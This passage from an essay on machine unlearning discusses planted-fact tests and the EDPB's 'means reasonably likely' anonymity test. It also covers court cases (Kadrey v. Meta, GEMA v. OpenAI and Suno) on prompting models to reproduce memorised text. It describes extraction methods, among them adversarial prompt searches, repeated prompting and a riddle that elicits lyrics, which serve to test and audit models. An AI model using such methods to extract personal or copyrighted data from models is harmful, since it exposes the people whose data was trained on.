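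A developer could issue a similar challenge for unlearning by training a model on long random strings, unlearning them, and publishing the weights with a cryptographic fingerprint of each string. Anyone who recovered a string could prove it by showing that its fingerprint matched a published one. The strings would have to be long, because an attacker could find a six-digit number by computing the fingerprints of all million possibilities. The challenge would also need many strings. If an attack works on one string in 1,000, a single string would almost certainly not be vulnerable, but a set of 3,000 would include a vulnerable string 95 per cent of the time. Naor solves the same problem for factoring by building the challenge from many numbers.

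This reply lacks an independent assumption. Naor imagines a cryptographer who bases a new signature scheme on an assumption that may be no weaker than "this scheme is secure", which makes the proof nearly circular. The common unlearning methods for language models are in this position because no one has shown that breaking them would require solving a problem like factoring. A developer can therefore assume only that the method itself works. An unsolved challenge somewhat supports that assumption, and the support grows with the number of capable people who have tried. A new unlearning method may have been tested only against the attacks in the paper that introduced it, whereas cryptographers have tried to factor large numbers for decades.

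Planting facts with random answers solves the problem of lucky guesses, as unlearning random noise does. Suppose a developer decides the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about invented people by coin toss, trains a model on them and then unlearns them. An attacker with no information would get 60 or more right less than 3 per cent of the time, so a score of 80 would be strong evidence of leftover information. The coin tosses also make the mutual information in the definition meaningful for a single model, because each of the 100 facts could have had the other answer.

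A score near 50 would still show only that this attacker found nothing. It would also provide little evidence about knowledge that can be inferred from other knowledge, since random answers can't be inferred from anything else the model knows. A developer who knows which facts are planted could remove them more carefully than the rest, so an auditor would have to choose the planted facts and keep some of them secret until the test.

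Planted facts may also be easier to remove than real ones. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, two methods that had apparently removed random birthdays left most pretrained knowledge recoverable. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. Planting the random facts in the pretraining data would make the test more realistic, but the developer would have to do this before anyone asked for a removal.

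## A legal test between the two: means reasonably likely to be used

Developers can plant facts only if they plan a test before training. Regulators also have to judge models already in use that may contain data about real people, and they cannot wait for a proof that covers every attacker. European data protection law has a test for these cases that considers only what someone could reasonably be expected to try.

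The GDPR applies only to information about people whom someone can identify. Information is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, if nobody could identify the person using "all the means reasonably likely to be used". In 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked how this applies to AI models trained on personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of the opinion when they investigate a model.

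A developer has a lot to gain if its model is anonymous, because the GDPR then does not apply to running it, even if the developer broke the law when it trained the model on personal data. Anyone who runs a model that is not anonymous is processing personal data and needs a legal basis.

Anonymity concerns everyone in the training data and an unlearning request usually concerns one person, but both depend on whether someone can still extract a person's data from the model. CNIL's guidance on the right to erasure uses the same criterion.

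### Two conditions for anonymity

The EDPB rejects the argument that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and someone may be able to recover it. Some models can never be anonymous, for example one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Authorities have to judge most others case by case, and a model must meet two conditions:

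- **Extraction:** the likelihood that someone can extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant. This includes attacks that make little or no use of prompts.
- **Queries:** the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, "intentionally or not", is also insignificant.

The two conditions roughly match the distinction between removal and suppression. A filter on the model's answers can help a developer meet the query condition, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights. A developer who relies on a filter must therefore also show that outsiders are unlikely to get the weights.

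The EDPB takes the word "insignificant" from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court regarded the risk of identification as insignificant if identifying the person was illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The risk does not have to be zero, but the EDPB does not set a numerical limit.

To decide which means are reasonably likely, authorities may consider:

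- the training data, the model and the training procedure, including how unusual the records are;
- the context in which the developer releases or uses the model, including limits on access;
- additional information that would help to identify someone and that an attacker may have;
- the cost and time of obtaining that information;
- the technology available at the time, and how it is developing.

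The first factor fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that emails with rare area codes leaked more than ordinary ones. Under the second, a model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with an unknown range of methods. Authorities should also consider attackers the developer never meant to have access.

The EDPB names several attacks that a developer might test, including membership inference, exfiltration, and regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training data. It also lists attribute inference, in which an attacker tries to work out something about a person whose data was in the training set, and model inversion and reconstruction, in which an attacker tries to rebuild training data from the model.

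The EDPB acknowledges that passing such tests is evidence only that a model resists the attacks tested. Authorities therefore also examine how the developer built the model, including how it filtered the data and whether it used differential privacy. They should expect documents that include a threat model and the test results. If an authority cannot confirm from this evidence that the measures were effective, it may find that the developer has failed to meet its duty of accountability, so doubt that testing leaves unresolved can count against the developer.

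### Neither an average nor an unlimited maximum

The EDPB does not express its test as a formula, but one can write it as

$$\max_{i\in P}\ \max_{m\in\mathcal{M}_t}\ \Pr[\,m\text{ yields personal data about person }i\,]\ \le\ \eta.$$

Here $P$ is the set of people in the training data, and $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the set of means that someone is reasonably likely to use at time $t$. Each means $m$ includes a method and an attack budget, such as 1,000 prompts. The threshold $\eta$ is the highest likelihood that still counts as insignificant. The table compares this reading with the four choices that anyone defining a standard for forgetting has to make.

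| What varies | Rule in the opinion | Average or maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Every question that someone is reasonably likely to ask, even by accident | Maximum over a limited set |
| Sampled answer | The likelihood of a leak must be insignificant | Probability of a leak within the attack budget |
| Fact | The limit applies to "any data subject" | Maximum over people |
| Attacker | All the means reasonably likely to be used | Maximum over a limited class |

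A developer whose model exposes one person cannot rely on a low average, but does not have to defeat an attacker whom nobody could reasonably expect. The model that reveals an address in response to one phrasing out of 1,000 would almost certainly fail the test, because anyone with a short script can try every phrasing. If finding the right phrasing cost a billion dollars, the model would probably pass, even though an attacker with unlimited resources could still get the address.

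The EDPB does not specify how many queries the likelihood should cover. Because the query condition includes accidental disclosure, it would make sense to count all the queries a model is likely to receive, and so to use the aggregate risk that Jones and colleagues try to forecast.

The test also does not exclude guesses. The EDPB includes inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically, so a plausible guess about someone in the training data may count against the model. On a literal reading, the same guess from a retrained model would not count, because the conditions cover only people whose data the developer used for training. An unlearned model and a retrained one could therefore give identical answers about a person but differ in legal status.

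### Whose prompts count in court

Courts have considered a similar question in copyright cases. A rights holder who wants to prove that a model contains a text has to make the model produce it, and the developer can reply that ordinary users would never write the prompts used to do so. The courts were ruling on memorised text under copyright law, not on unlearning under the GDPR, but their decisions still show which attackers judges take seriously.

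OpenAI made this objection in February 2024, when it asked a New York court to dismiss parts of the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit. It argued that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had prompted the model with passages from the articles it was trying to extract, and that normal people do not use the product this way. This argument concerns how often readers will see the articles, but it is much weaker as an argument that the model does not contain them, because a model will not reproduce hundreds of words by chance, and the opening of an article does not supply the rest.

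Prompts designed to extract text helped the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (United States District Court, N.D. California, 2025). Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, arguing, among other things, that Llama could reproduce parts of them. Meta had trained the models further to stop them from memorising and repeating certain text. When its expert tested them with adversarial prompts, no model produced more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens from the model most prone to repeating text in 60 per cent of tests, and testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

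Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could currently use Llama to read the books in any meaningful way, and called this part of the authors' case a clear loser. His reasoning is worst-case, since ordinary users will presumably extract less than an expert trying to extract as much as possible. It still relies on failed attacks, which cannot rule out a better attack. But the authors' expert had a strong incentive to find longer passages, so her failure is stronger evidence than the failure of Meta's expert.

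The case also shows that a verdict depends on what counts as a leak. The model leaked in 60 per cent of the tests if any 50-token passage counts, but hardly at all if a leak means enough text to replace the book. The second measure would be far too lenient for personal data, because a name, address and telephone number fit into 50 tokens.

The decision affects only the thirteen authors. Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances, but these authors had made the wrong arguments. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc* as active, with other copyright claims still proceeding.

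### Simple questions and repeated ones

GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, won against OpenAI at the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) in November 2025 with much simpler prompts. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns the lyrics of nine German songs and two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked for a song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus and the first and second verses. The answers differed somewhat from the originals but were clearly recognisable.

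The prompts differed somewhat from an ordinary customer's. For GPT-4o, the lawyers had set up custom versions, switched off web search and added an instruction that the chatbot knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. They also knew the right answers, like the data owner who tests a model in Patil and colleagues' work. Even so, the court considered the prompts very simple and found it implausible that GEMA had provoked the outputs.

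OpenAI tried to show how a user can provoke a model into outputting lyrics. Its example was a riddle with thirteen small tasks, such as naming another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. The combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The riddle is an extreme case of a prompt that supplies the answer. LG München I accepted that users can provoke outputs but found the riddle very different from GEMA's short questions. The court also found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

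When the court decided whether the models contained copies of the lyrics, it used the prompts only as evidence of what was in the weights. It added that a copy can exist even if reading it requires special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, though it noted that some legal scholars disagree. On this view, a developer could infringe copyright even if no ordinary user could see the text. But the prompts themselves mattered when the court decided who was responsible for the outputs. Responsibility might pass to a user who provokes an output, but it stays with the developer if the prompts are simple.

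The first question resembles the EDPB's extraction condition but is not limited to reasonably likely means. Under this approach, a developer who suppressed the lyrics without removing them might still have a copy in the model. The judgment may not stand, because OpenAI has challenged it. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in August 2026 that the case was under appeal (*GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026).

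GEMA's second case, against the music generator Suno, involved repeated prompting. According to LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style for each of six songs, without any instructions about melody or harmony. They entered identical prompts 4 times for one song, 124 times for another and 176 times for a third. GEMA told the court that for each song it had then chosen the output that showed the infringement most strikingly, which in leak@k terms means taking the maximum over many draws.

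These attempts were cheap. Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts give 352 recordings, and a $10 monthly subscription covers 500. On price alone, this would be a means reasonably likely to be used, but few people would make hundreds of recordings to hear a song they could easily stream.

The court held Suno responsible for the outputs because the prompts did not determine the specific music, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains in *KI-Flash* (2026). But it rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the works available to the public. Under German law, this requires that people can access a work at a time of their choosing, and the court was not convinced that they could when it might take up to 176 identical prompts. GEMA succeeded instead under a broader right of communication to the public, despite the repeated prompts. This judgment was also not final when SKW Schwarz described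 it in August 2026.

### A model can lose its status without changing

Under the reasonable-means test, the attacker a developer must plan for depends on the model's circumstances. A developer of a small internal tool does not have to plan for an intelligence agency that has no interest in it, but a company that publishes its model's weights has to expect skilled attackers. The test avoids both an average-case standard that ignores determined attackers and a worst-case standard that no useful model could meet. It also takes costs into account, which purely technical standards leave out unless someone adds an attack budget.

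The attacker's motive is less clearly part of the test. The EDPB lists costs, time and technology but not motive, which matters only because a means that nobody wants to use is not "likely" to be used. People may go to much more trouble to find a politician's medical records than a stranger's, so the same attack could be reasonably likely to be used against one and not the other. A developer cannot easily predict this for millions of people.

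The phrase "reasonably likely" is also vague, so a claim based on it is hard to refute. The threat model that the EDPB expects in the documentation can help, because the developer can use it to name the attackers that the claim covers.

A more serious weakness is that the means reasonably likely to be used change over time. Attackers may gain better tools, or someone may leak the weights of an internal model. An unrelated data breach may make it easier to link an output to a person. A model that met the test last year could therefore fail it today, even if its weights have not changed.

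A simple calculation illustrates the effect of falling costs. Suppose the cheapest successful attack costs $c_0$ today, the cost halves every $h$ years, and $b$ is the most that anyone is reasonably likely to spend. The attack becomes a reasonable means after

$$h\log_2\frac{c_0}{b}\ \text{ years}.$$

If the attack costs $100,000 now and the cost halves every year, it will fall below a $1,000 limit after about six and a half years, and the model will then lose its anonymity. Real costs would probably fall less evenly, because a new method can suddenly make an expensive attack cheap.

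For one unlearning method, the search for prompts by Rybak and colleagues raised the share of TOFU answers recovered from 2 to 60 per cent. The 2 per cent figure would be relevant only as long as nobody could reasonably be expected to run such a search.

The EDPB partly allows for this by telling authorities to consider technological developments as well as current technology. A developer should therefore leave a safety margin that lasts for the expected life of the model. Cryptographers similarly choose keys too long for anyone to break today and retire them later. But they can estimate how quickly computers will improve, while the next attack on an unlearning method may depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

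A model's status as anonymous should not be fixed at the date of its release, because an old finding of anonymity does not protect a person whose address anyone can now extract for a few dollars. A company that hosts its model can respond by adding a filter, unlearning the data again or withdrawing the model. But a company cannot recall weights it has published, and businesses that downloaded a supposedly anonymous model may find that they are now processing personal data.

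The risk is smaller for methods whose guarantees do not depend on the resources an attack requires. A model trained without any data about a person has nothing from that person's records to reveal, however good attacks become. Differential privacy's guarantee also holds against better attacks, though it is weaker for someone who appears in many records. Suppression has no such guarantee. It may satisfy the test as long as the known attacks require substantial resources, but the developer has to keep checking whether they still do.
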